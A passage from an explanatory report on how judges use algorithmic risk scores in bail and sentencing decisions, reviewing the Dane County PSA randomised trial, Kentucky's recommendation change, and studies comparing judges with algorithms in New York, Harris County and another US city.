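Scores are advisory, and a judge is supposed to reject some of them. A judge who cites a score when it seems right, and sets it aside when they know something it doesn't account for, will use scores selectively. Judge Garcia's decisions could be examples. A judge may also accept a prediction but reject the recommendation that follows from it. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues about people who repeatedly face public nuisance charges. Their risk scores for missing court are very high, but she thought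 keeping them in jail was counterproductive.

Research on other officials gives this defence some support. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line public officials about how they used algorithmic tools. Most often, they said they combined the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and they rarely just deferred to it. But these are again officials' own accounts, and someone who had decided in advance might honestly say they had combined the two.

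Lee and colleagues describe a study of child welfare hotline workers that provides stronger evidence, because the researchers could identify which scores were wrong. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on their screen misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could not have treated the wrong scores differently by just citing whichever scores suited them.

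Differences between judges are harder to explain as good judgement. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, studied a Virginia instrument that identifies low-risk people who could receive an alternative to the usual sentence. Only 42% of them received one, and the rate varied very widely between judges and between court circuits. If the facts of each case explained the decisions, judges with similar cases should have similar rates. But most of the judges surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment, which could explain some of the variation.

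Several kinds of evidence could help separate the two explanations:

| What researchers could examine | If judges use sound discretion | If judges use scores as cover |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's view before and after seeing the score | Some decisions change | Decisions stay the same, but the reasons change |
| Cases with similar facts | The same reason for rejecting a score applies to everyone | The reason appears only when it suits the outcome |
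| Scores known to be wrong | Judges reject them more often | Judges reject them only if they dislike the result |
| What happens to people whose scores judges reject as wrong | They differ from others with the same score in the way the judge expected | They behave like others with the same score |

Court transcripts could help with the second test. Esthappan recommends analysing them to measure more precisely how scores relate to decisions. Researchers could check, for example, whether a judge who disregards old convictions for one 62-year-old also disregards them for another, and whether this depends on race.

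Randomly varying the score a decision-maker sees can show whether a different score would have changed the decision. Lee and colleagues did this at a selective US university that used algorithmic scores to help admissions officers review applications. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale. For each of 19,545 applications, they showed officers the score from one model, chosen at random. On average, applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score.

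Courts could run a similar experiment without deliberately giving anyone a score from a worse instrument. If judges made the same decisions whichever instrument's score they saw, but cited the score only when it agreed with them, they would be using it to justify decisions made on other grounds. Unchanged decisions alone would not prove this, since judges might have better information than either instrument. Comparing defendants' later outcomes would help show whether they did, but only for defendants whom judges released.

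## What happened when courts gave judges risk scores?

A court can test how a risk score affects judges' decisions by randomly choosing the cases in which judges see it. Interviews cannot show what a judge would have decided without the score. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a test with the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, it was the first randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions in real criminal cases.

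A clerk numbered cases as they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff printed the PSA report for the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the commissioner, who is the judicial officer at a first hearing, while the software blocked printing in odd-numbered ones. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that one commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. The trial therefore mostly shows how one person responded to the PSA.

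At each hearing, the commissioner chose between a signature bond and cash bail. With a signature bond, the defendant signs a promise to return and pays nothing. Cash bail requires the defendant to deposit money before release, and anyone who can't may stay in jail until the case ends.

### What the commissioner had to go on

At hearings in Dane County, the commissioner usually had some independent evidence, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident and access to court records. Each morning, an assistant from the public defender's office tried to interview the new arrivals in jail about their work, their family in the county and how long they had lived there. The defence lawyer could then raise these facts at the hearing. But a hearing typically lasted three to seven minutes, and there were about 20 to 40 in an afternoon.

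Hanson told the researchers that he began the printout with the score for missing court and the missed dates behind it. He then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about, and then looked at the score for a new arrest. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse, and he doubted that the recommendation was based on evidence. But he called the PSA "the best tool I have", partly because it counted most of the things he already considered important.

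The printout also affected what the lawyers said. Hanson often encouraged them to frame their arguments around it or explain why they disagreed with it, although they had usually received it only minutes before. A defence lawyer who mentioned a client's job might therefore be responding to the score instead of giving a separate account of the client. Hanson also ordinarily ordered a signature bond if the prosecutor agreed to one, so a low score could change the outcome by leading the prosecutor to agree, even if Hanson did not rely on it himself.

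### The same number of signature bonds

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. Defendants received signature bonds in 705 cases with a PSA printout and 705 without one. Although these totals are equal, separating the cases by what the PSA recommended suggests that it did affect decisions.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
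|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The printout seems to have led to more cash bail for some defendants and less for others, and the two changes almost exactly cancelled out. Judges followed the recommendations 5.6 percentage points more often (standard error 2.0), an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

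Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that figure (69.9%) comes from the hearings without the printout. The commissioner could not have been following recommendations he had not seen. He matched them partly by luck and partly because his decisions and the PSA's recommendations both depended on things like past convictions and missed court dates. If he had given out the same number of signature bonds at random, he would have matched the PSA in about 57% of cases.

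The printout may also have had opposite effects for women and men. In the same 1,891 cases, 79% of women received signature bonds without the printout and 84% with it, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. *Experimental Evaluation* describes the evidence as only suggestive, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) is the final report and covers all 30 months. It gives the example of people who scored 5 for risk of a new arrest, as Daniel Hale did. Of those people, 58% received signature bonds without the printout and 45% with it. Most of the others had to pay $500 or less, but even a small sum can keep someone who doesn't have it in jail.

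The trial tested the whole printout, which listed the person's record as well as the score, so it cannot show whether the 5 itself made the commissioners tougher. Hanson believed that the staff who prepared the printout had searched more databases than he could. If it revealed an open charge that he would otherwise have missed, he may have been responding to the charge rather than the score.

The trial may also have understated the PSA's influence. Hanson thought that as he grew familiar with the instrument, he became better at guessing what it would have produced in the odd-numbered cases. Some defendants were also arrested more than once, so a commissioner could remember a record from an earlier printout. Both effects would make the two groups of decisions more alike.

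Greiner and colleagues found in the first year's data that bail decisions also varied less when the commissioner had the printout. The same statistics would appear whether he was treating similar defendants more consistently, which is one of the main arguments for using scores, or giving less weight to what was unusual about each person.

### Did the decisions improve?

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. The commissioner could require cash bail from someone who would have attended court and committed no new offence on a signature bond, or give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a new offence. The first kind is hard to count because nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post cash bail would have done on a signature bond, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem.

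Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 700 in each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If the commissioner gave signature bonds to 550 of those 700 without the printout and to 560 with it, he required unnecessary cash bail from 150 people in the first group and 140 in the second. The researchers can observe the 550 and the 560, but not the 700. If the 700 were really 650, the difference would still be 10, because randomisation makes the unknown figure about equal in both groups, so it cancels out when they are compared.

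The printout changed some decisions, but the comparison showed no statistically significant difference in either kind of mistake, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new offences or violent offences. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large improvement is unlikely.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed every PSA recommendation automatically. No real cases worked this way, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. They found that the PSA alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioner did. In their analysis of violent offences, the PSA alone would also have made more mistakes overall.

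Whether the commissioner did better than the PSA depends on how bad each type of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data clearly favoured the commissioner only if one unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as one signature bond for a person who then missed court. For violent offences, the threshold was 0.35. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and the data did not clearly favour the PSA at any of them.

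This result supports human judgement less than it may seem to. Dane County's chart, which turned the scores into recommendations, called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the commissioner required it in about 25%. A more lenient chart using the same scores might have compared better with his decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues got a similar result from Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, which was also harsher than the commissioner. But they gave it only the facts the PSA uses, so it had less information than he did, and much stronger models are now available.

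### Why later behaviour stayed the same

In the full trial, Danser and colleagues found no significant change in missed court dates, new crimes, violent crimes, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it.

They suggest two likely explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly from one score to the next. The other is that the type of bail had little effect on defendants' behavior. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision and not under another.

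If that estimate is right, the trial was very unlikely to detect a change in behaviour. Among people with Hale's score, the printout led commissioners to move about 13 in 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 respond to bail, fewer than one person in 100 would behave differently. The crime figures would therefore have looked much the same whether commissioners followed every score blindly or checked each one carefully.

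The people involved had expected the printout to have more effect. A judge may sincerely believe that a tool is helping, but that belief is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. In December 2019, the researchers asked Hanson what he would say if the printout had no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail. He replied, "I'd be astonished." Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report.

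### Kentucky changed the advice and kept the score

Dane County's printout combined a prediction with a recommendation, but researchers can study the recommendation separately in Kentucky. Judges there already had risk predictions. In June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores, but no recommendation about defendants with high scores. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses this change as a natural experiment, with cases from 2011 to 2013.

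Albright first compared the change in decisions about low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change in decisions about high-risk defendants over the same period. This should remove the effect of anything that influenced all of these decisions equally, such as a general move away from money bail. The second comparison covered only defendants just above and just below the line between moderate and high risk. Decisions about these two groups already differed somewhat before June 2011, so Albright subtracted that earlier difference from the later one.

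Both methods gave an increase of about 50% in decisions without money bail, or 10 to 15 percentage points across all low-risk and moderate-risk cases. For example, if judges had previously released 25 in 100 such defendants without money bail, they would now release 37 or 38.

The judges had received no new information about risk, because the predictions were the same as before. Albright thinks the recommendations protected them from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may be blamed less if the state legislature had recommended release, and more if the judge ignored its recommendation.

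Albright says only that the results are consistent with this explanation, and others would fit too. Some judges may have taken the recommendation as the legislature's view of how much risk is acceptable, and others may have welcomed a default that saved them time. Under any of these explanations, the recommendation changed many decisions without giving judges any new information about the defendant.

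A corroboration rule would do little about this kind of influence. A judge could have had ample evidence that a defendant was a moderate risk both before and after June 2011, and still have decided the case differently after that date. These recommendations also favoured release, whereas corroboration rules are mainly meant to stop judges from jailing people based on a score. Kentucky's experience shows that advice can strongly influence judges, but not that they would follow advice to detain people just as readily.

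### How fair-minded judges can produce a racial gap

The recommendations in Kentucky helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the advice to be lenient.

A gap can arise this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two judges each let 30% of defendants go without money bail. The first hears the cases of 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second hears those of 20 white and 80 Black defendants. After the recommendations arrive, the first judge raises the rate to 50% for everyone, and the second changes nothing. The overall rate is then 46% for white defendants and 34% for Black defendants, up from 30% for both.

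An appeal court that reviewed either judge's cases would find nothing wrong, because the gap appears only in a comparison of the two courtrooms. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt the recommendations gave them less political protection.

Megan Stevenson had studied the same reform in a 2018 paper. Albright credits that paper with showing how much an algorithm's effects in practice can differ from its effects in theory. Stevenson also found that differing responses across the state could widen racial gaps. Albright added to this work by separating the recommendation from the prediction and comparing cases near the cut-off.

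### Fading influence in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk instrument for sentencing in 2003 to identify low-risk people who could avoid prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a 2024 study of it by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges often departed from its recommendations. Defendants' age, marital status and employment helped predict departures towards more lenient sentences, and race helped predict longer sentences for Black defendants.

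Age is especially hard for a corroboration rule to handle. A judge at sentencing could accept that young people reoffend more often and still think that a 21-year-old like Hale deserves another chance. That judge would depart from the advice without doubting the prediction, so a researcher would be wrong to count the departure as a rejection of the score.

The racial pattern is harder to defend. Judges' freedom to reject scores did not benefit all defendants equally. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group, but it could also come partly from facts in the files that the researchers did not have.

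Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons to imprison those particular people, the real increase in reoffending would be larger.

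The advice influenced judges less over time. They may have learned where the instrument made errors, or they may have stopped paying attention to it, in which case they were neither relying on it too much nor checking it.

### Comparing courts before and after

Most other field studies are not randomized. In a 2019 meta-analysis described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of courts that had adopted risk instruments. The odds of detention or imprisonment fell by 37%, and the odds of reoffending fell by 15%.

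Odds ratios are easy to misread. If a court locked up 40% of defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower that to about 30%. If 30% of people reoffended, an odds ratio of 0.85 would lower that to about 27%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but the drop in defendants locked up would be a major change for most courts if the instrument caused it.

Viljoen and colleagues were not confident that it had. They judged more than half the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

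Someone who compared Dane County in 2015 with Dane County in 2018 might have credited the PSA with the effects of other reforms. Around the time it adopted the PSA, the county also shortened the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, stopped requiring drug tests for every released defendant, and began texting people reminders of their court dates. The randomised trial avoided this problem because defendants with odd and even case numbers went through the same reformed system.

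The same problem applies to an encouraging result from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, one of the first places to use the PSA. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, the county released more defendants after it adopted the PSA and related policies, without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. This is good evidence that a court can release more people safely, but it doesn't show how much the scores contributed or whether judges examined them.

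The evidence on race is similarly limited. A 2024 review of 21 articles, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found little sign that risk instruments had increased racial or ethnic disparities, but it also criticized the shortage of high-quality studies.

### Have judges relied too much on scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They point to the scores' modest effects overall, judges' frequent overrides, the lack of change in decision errors in Dane County and the scores' fading influence in Virginia. They think this should ease lawyers' fears about automation bias, though they want more studies that follow judges over time.

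They are right that none of these courts simply handed its decisions to an algorithm, which was the most extreme fear. The Dane County commissioner went against the PSA in about a quarter of cases even when he had the printout. But a judge can rely too much on scores without following all of them. A corroboration rule depends on whether the judge rejects a score when there is good reason to.

Suppose a printout recommends cash bail for 35 of 100 defendants and a signature bond for the other 65. Twenty of the recommendations are wrong, ten too harsh and ten too lenient, and information in the files could reveal these errors. One judge finds and corrects all 20. Another doesn't read the files, but overrides ten cash bail recommendations and ten signature bond recommendations at random to seem independent. A third follows every recommendation.

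| | Reads the files | Overrides at random | Always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the printout | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Defendants who must pay cash bail | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | about 4 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions | 0 | about 32 | 20 |

The first two judges have the same agreement rate, although one checked everything and the other checked nothing. All three require cash bail from the same number of people. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that judges are examining scores. Establishing whether their overrides are usually right requires separate evidence.

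An average also gives clear cases the same weight as close ones. PBS Wisconsin reported on a 2018 hearing before another Dane County commissioner, Brian Asmus. The defendant faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once. Asmus called the decision a "close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond. The man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but in October he broke the promise he had signed.

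A recommendation can most easily change the outcome in close cases like this. Suppose that in 89 of every 100 cases, the facts are so clear that the printout changes nothing. In the other 11, the commissioner would agree with the PSA half the time without seeing it, and every time after seeing it. The printout would then decide every close case, and the overall agreement rate would rise by 5.5 percentage points, almost exactly the increase in Dane County. But a small effect spread across all the cases could produce the same increase, and the printout would then decide very few of the close ones.

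The view that risk scores influence judges in hidden ways also has direct support from the shifts measured by Albright and by Danser and colleagues, and from the opposite effects on poor and better-off defendants in the experiment with 340 judges. These findings are compatible with the small average effects that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report.

Influence is not necessarily a fault, however. The evidence from Dane County does not suggest that the commissioner was wrong to move towards the PSA, because his mistakes did not become significantly more or less common. It also does not show whether he moved after comparing the score with the rest of the file or simply because the score was there.

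### Data that could show whether a judge checked

One good test comes from clerical errors in sentencing guidelines, which give judges a recommended range based on the offence and the defendant's record. Albright describes a 2012 study of these guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl. Officials sometimes calculated the range wrongly, and ranges that were too high or too low changed the sentences people received. These mistakes should have had little effect if judges had checked the calculation or compared the result carefully with the case.

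Those guidelines are not risk scores, and a judge might have less reason to question a calculation that looks like simple arithmetic. Still, these were real sentences, and researchers knew which recommendations were wrong. Courts that use the PSA could identify similar errors by recalculating old scores. If staff had recorded someone else's conviction, researchers could check whether the judge noticed or the defendant got a harsher decision.

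Another trial could test which part of the printout caused the shift in Dane County. Some commissioners would see only the criminal record that staff had compiled, others would see the record and the scores, and a third group would also see the recommendation. If the record alone produced the shift, commissioners were responding to facts they could check. If most of the shift appeared only when the recommendation was added, it would be harder to attribute to evidence about the defendant.

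Dane County may already have some of the information needed for a third test. The public defender's office kept a copy of the one-page form from each morning's jail interview, which recorded the person's work, family and time in the county. Researchers did not have this information when they first analysed the trial. With permission to use it, they could compare people who had the same high score but different ties to the area. If the commissioner was weighing the score against other evidence, the printout should have increased cash bail less for people whose lawyers had told him about a steady job and a family nearby than for people with no such ties. If the increase was the same for both groups, he probably made little use of those ties to check the score.

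## When judges override a score, are they usually right?

Overrides are worth having only if they correct more errors than they add, which is hard to measure. In one large US city, judges released 3,142 people whom an algorithm had recommended detaining, and 71% of them neither missed court nor had a new arrest. A judge who chose at random from the people recommended for detention might have had a similar record, because even most people with the highest scores appear in court and are not rearrested. The same judges also jailed 3,784 people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing, and nobody can observe what those people would have done if released.

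### The missing outcomes

The selective labels problem also makes this question hard to answer. Suppose a judge hears the cases of 100 people with Daniel Hale's score of 5, releases 60 and jails 40. Eighteen of the 60 have a new arrest, a rate of 30%. A researcher could assume that the other 40 would have had the same rate if released, which would mean 12 more arrests. But that assumes the judge had no useful information when choosing whom to jail, and the researcher is trying to find out whether the judge did. The true number might be 20 if the judge recognised the most dangerous people, or only six if irrelevant details misled the judge.

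How judges compare with the algorithm depends heavily on this guess about what jailed people would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared the judges in the city described above with the algorithm. They found that 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm if every jailed person would have stayed out of trouble, but that none did if every jailed person would have got into trouble.

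Random assignment of cases helps narrow the range. In many courts, a defendant's judge depends on who happens to be on duty, so over many cases each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release far more of them than others. The outcomes of lenient judges' cases show what happens to some of the people a strict judge would have jailed.

Suppose some judges release 80% of defendants, and 12% of those released get into trouble, while other judges release 90%, and 14% of those released get into trouble. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone, and so has no missing outcomes, gives an estimate of 16%. Researchers can repeat this for defendants with a score of 5 or less, then 4 or less, and so on, to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

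This works only if the line stays straight beyond the data. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of defendants would get into trouble if the city released everyone. When they let the line curve, the estimate was 13.5%.

### Comparing 62 judges with the algorithm

The study covered 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for a new arrest produced a recommendation to detain. The report also listed facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the person's address, details of the charge and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes.

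Judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. Angelova and colleagues counted anyone who stayed in jail as detained, including people who couldn't pay bail, so some of these departures may have been unintentional.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise, a strict judge might look more accurate because they released fewer people. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 128 of them get into trouble. If the algorithm had released the 800 people with the lowest scores, 112 would have got into trouble. Compared with the algorithm, the judge released 16 more people who got into trouble and, because both released 800, jailed 16 more who would not have.

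Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released people by 2.4 percentage points. The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, so a judge in that group may still have been right in many individual cases. The 90% estimate is the same in the later journal version.

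A more striking estimate, that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing people at random, is much less certain. It has a standard error of 14 points, and it falls to 41% without an adjustment for the time and shift of each hearing, or to 20% if the analysis counts only missed court dates. The main estimate is steadier, ranging from 76% to 98% in the same alternative analyses.

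The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and probably not just by luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who had done one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half did about 0.7 points worse in the second. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify the 10%, so the city could not have let only those judges override the algorithm.

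The Dane County commissioner did better relative to his risk assessment instrument than the judges in this study did relative to theirs, but he heard from lawyers before deciding. The judges had little besides a printed report and might have done better with more information.

### What the better judges noticed

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. The better group included any judge with at least a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm, so it is larger than the 10% of judges who beat it and probably includes some who did not. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for people with similar scores. A court that monitored only override rates could not have told the two groups apart.

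They differed more in how they used facts outside the score. For each fact, the table shows how much more or less likely release was, in percentage points, for people it applied to than for otherwise similar people with the same score.

| Fact in the report | Better judges | Weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of violence against an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Aggravating factor noted by a pretrial officer | −0.5 | +2.3 |
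| Address outside the state | −3.3 | −9.1 |
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 |
| On probation or parole (already in the score) | −12.5 | −14.5 |

The weaker judges reacted more strongly to an out-of-state address, which Angelova and colleagues say is not particularly predictive of trouble, and less strongly to violence against an adult, which they say is predictive. They do not report the figures behind either statement in their 2023 paper.

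Giving too much weight to an out-of-state address is one of the habits that distinguished the weaker judges. Such an address counts as independent evidence here, and it sounds relevant because someone who lives elsewhere seems less likely to come back for court. If Hale lived across the state line, a judge could satisfy even a strict corroboration rule by citing his address, and still be giving it too much weight.

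Aggravating factors are harder to interpret. The officer most often noted one because the person seemed to be a threat to the community. The better judges barely reacted to these factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that these judges were significantly less likely to release people with such factors, but that is true only in comparison with the weaker judges. The officer could also formally recommend overriding the algorithm, which the analysis counted separately. These recommendations were nearly always for detention, and they lowered the chance of release by 21 percentage points with the better judges and 24 with the weaker ones. Judges may have responded to most of the officer's concerns through these recommendations.

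The last row of the table shows double counting. The score already included probation and parole, but both groups of judges were much less likely to release people on probation or parole than other people with the same score. The better judges did well despite making this mistake.

Only about 3% of defendants had an out-of-state address, so judges' different reactions to it would change about two decisions in 1,000. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 3.5 points higher under the weaker judges than under the algorithm. The judges' usual responses to facts in the report accounted for about one of those points, and the rest came from decisions that followed no pattern the researchers could find there.

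Judges sometimes made such decisions in response to another person's case. After a judge heard a case in which an unrelated defendant on pretrial release had been charged with a homicide or another serious violent felony, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The drop was 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 for white defendants, and it was concentrated among people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. The weaker judges seemed to account for the whole effect, although the difference between them and the other judges fell just short of statistical significance.

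Angelova and colleagues suggest that the better judges made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. But if treatment and supervision help people to stay out of trouble, some of the better judges may have changed what defendants did, without being better at predicting it. The better judges were 9 points more likely than the weaker ones to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail.

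Experience did not predict which judges would do well. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the judges' characteristics together.

### Releasing the riskiest people in New York

An earlier, widely cited study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion about judges in New York City. Judges there decide whether to release defendants by predicting whether they would miss court, according to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024). Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to make the same prediction and compared its results with the judges' decisions. They too relied on the court's random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency.

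As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it, judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Suppose a court has 100 people at each level and releases 60 of each. About 74 of the 120 will get into trouble. If the court instead released all 100 of the lower-risk people and 20 of the higher-risk ones, it would release the same number of people, but only about 63 would get into trouble.

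If the model was well calibrated at the top of the scale, the judges did not pick out the safer people among those scored at 75%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the model well calibrated, and researchers could check that only against the outcomes of people whom judges had released. Good calibration at that level would mean that about three-quarters of the released people did get into trouble. If the judges had released people because they knew something reassuring about them, the share should have been lower.

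Strict judges jailed more people than lenient judges did, but the additional people came from all levels of predicted risk. As a result, strict judges jailed many people who would probably have returned to court, and still released some of the riskiest.

Judges were most likely to mistakenly release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and they tended to mistake low-risk people for high-risk when it was serious. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that judges give the charge too much weight because it is usually the first thing they learn about a case and is easy to picture. Hale's charge of stealing a car might make him seem likely to run, even if people with that charge are no more likely to miss court than others with his record.

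Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following their model could have reduced crime, which they measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could have reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates come from simulations, and real judges would not have followed every recommendation.

They also trained a model to imitate the judges instead of predicting what defendants would do, and it did better than the judges. The model presumably repeated the judges' usual mistakes, such as giving too much weight to the charge, but it treated similar cases alike. The judges' departures from their own habits must therefore have made their decisions worse on average. Angelova and colleagues found the same for the weaker judges in the city they studied, but the stronger judges did better than a model that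 imitated them.

### At least a fifth of judges

A judge who disagrees with a model may have different priorities. Some judges think it is much worse to release someone who then misses court than to jail someone unnecessarily, and others think the opposite. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a statistical test for mistakes that different priorities cannot explain.

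Suppose a judge jails people with a 20% risk and releases otherwise similar people with a 40% risk. Strictness could explain jailing both groups, and leniency could explain releasing both, but neither explains jailing only the safer group. If the judge cares only about avoiding mistaken jailings and mistaken releases, the judge must be wrong about which group is riskier, because no way of weighing those two errors would justify these decisions.

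Rambachan applied the test to the New York data that Kleinberg and colleagues had used, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. This is compatible with the 90% in the other city because the two studies counted different things. Angelova and colleagues counted every judge who did worse than an algorithm on average, even if the cause was inconsistency. Rambachan counted only judges whose decisions clearly conflicted with the evidence about risk under any reasonable priorities, which excludes judges whose mistakes could also be explained by their priorities.

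According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan found that letting an algorithm decide only the cases where judges made systematic mistakes would be better than leaving every decision to the judges. It was less clear whether an algorithm should make all the decisions, because that depended on how bad each kind of error is.

### Decisions that fit a short formula

If judges often used facts specific to the case, their decisions should be hard to reproduce from court records alone. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, tried to do this using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Most came from the more serious misdemeanour cases. The magistrates heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, then decided whether to release the person without requiring money up front.

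The researchers fitted a small decision tree to each magistrate's decisions. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the person is under 25 and whether they have a pending case, that leads to a yes or a no. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five questions per case matched at least 85% of the decisions.

For that result, Manchanda and colleagues first removed the cases that none of the best trees could predict, about 18% of the total, and then fitted the final trees. A tree that matches 85% of the remaining cases matches only about 70% of all cases. The magistrates also refused release without money in 82.5% of cases, so a formula that always predicted refusal would often match their decisions. The researchers partly addressed this by checking that the trees could predict both kinds of decision. For one magistrate, Judge 4, the tree was about 92% accurate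 overall and 93% accurate when both kinds were weighted equally.

The removed cases are the most relevant to corroboration. The researchers read the records of 100 of them and traced every one to an error on a form, a record from outside the county, or a detail of the case that was missing from the data. In one, the defendant explained that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. Two other men with similar records were each accused of assaulting a family member. The magistrate released the one accused of slamming a car door on a woman's ankle, but not the one accused of repeatedly punching his wife and hitting their baby.

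Manchanda and colleagues removed these cases as noise, which makes sense if the aim is to describe a magistrate's usual rule, but doing so also removed some of the best evidence that magistrates consider the facts. The man who had been in custody is a good example of what a judge checking a score should find. If Hale missed court last spring because he was in custody, the missed date is much weaker evidence of whether he will come next time.

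The results suggest that magistrates mostly follow habits and sometimes make exceptions for particular facts. We can't tell whether those exceptions were wise, because the study did not measure what happened to the people released. A short formula could also match decisions that magistrates had thought about carefully, if the additional facts usually supported the same decision as the record.

The differences between magistrates are harder to defend. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The models of Judges 4 and 9 gave different results in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. A 21-year-old like Hale could therefore expect the decision to depend on which of the two judges was on duty.

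British research had found similar habits much earlier. In a 2001 experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, people who make bail decisions judged a set of cases. A rule that used only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the rule was noncompensatory, meaning that once one factor decides the case, nothing else can outweigh it. For example, if a judge refuses bail whenever the prosecutor objects, Hale's new job cannot help him after an objection. In 2003, Dhami found the same pattern in real decisions from two British courts.

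A simple rule can be a good one, since risk scores are simple rules too. But a judge who relies on two factors will rarely discover that a score is wrong because of a third factor.

### Mistakes or different aims?

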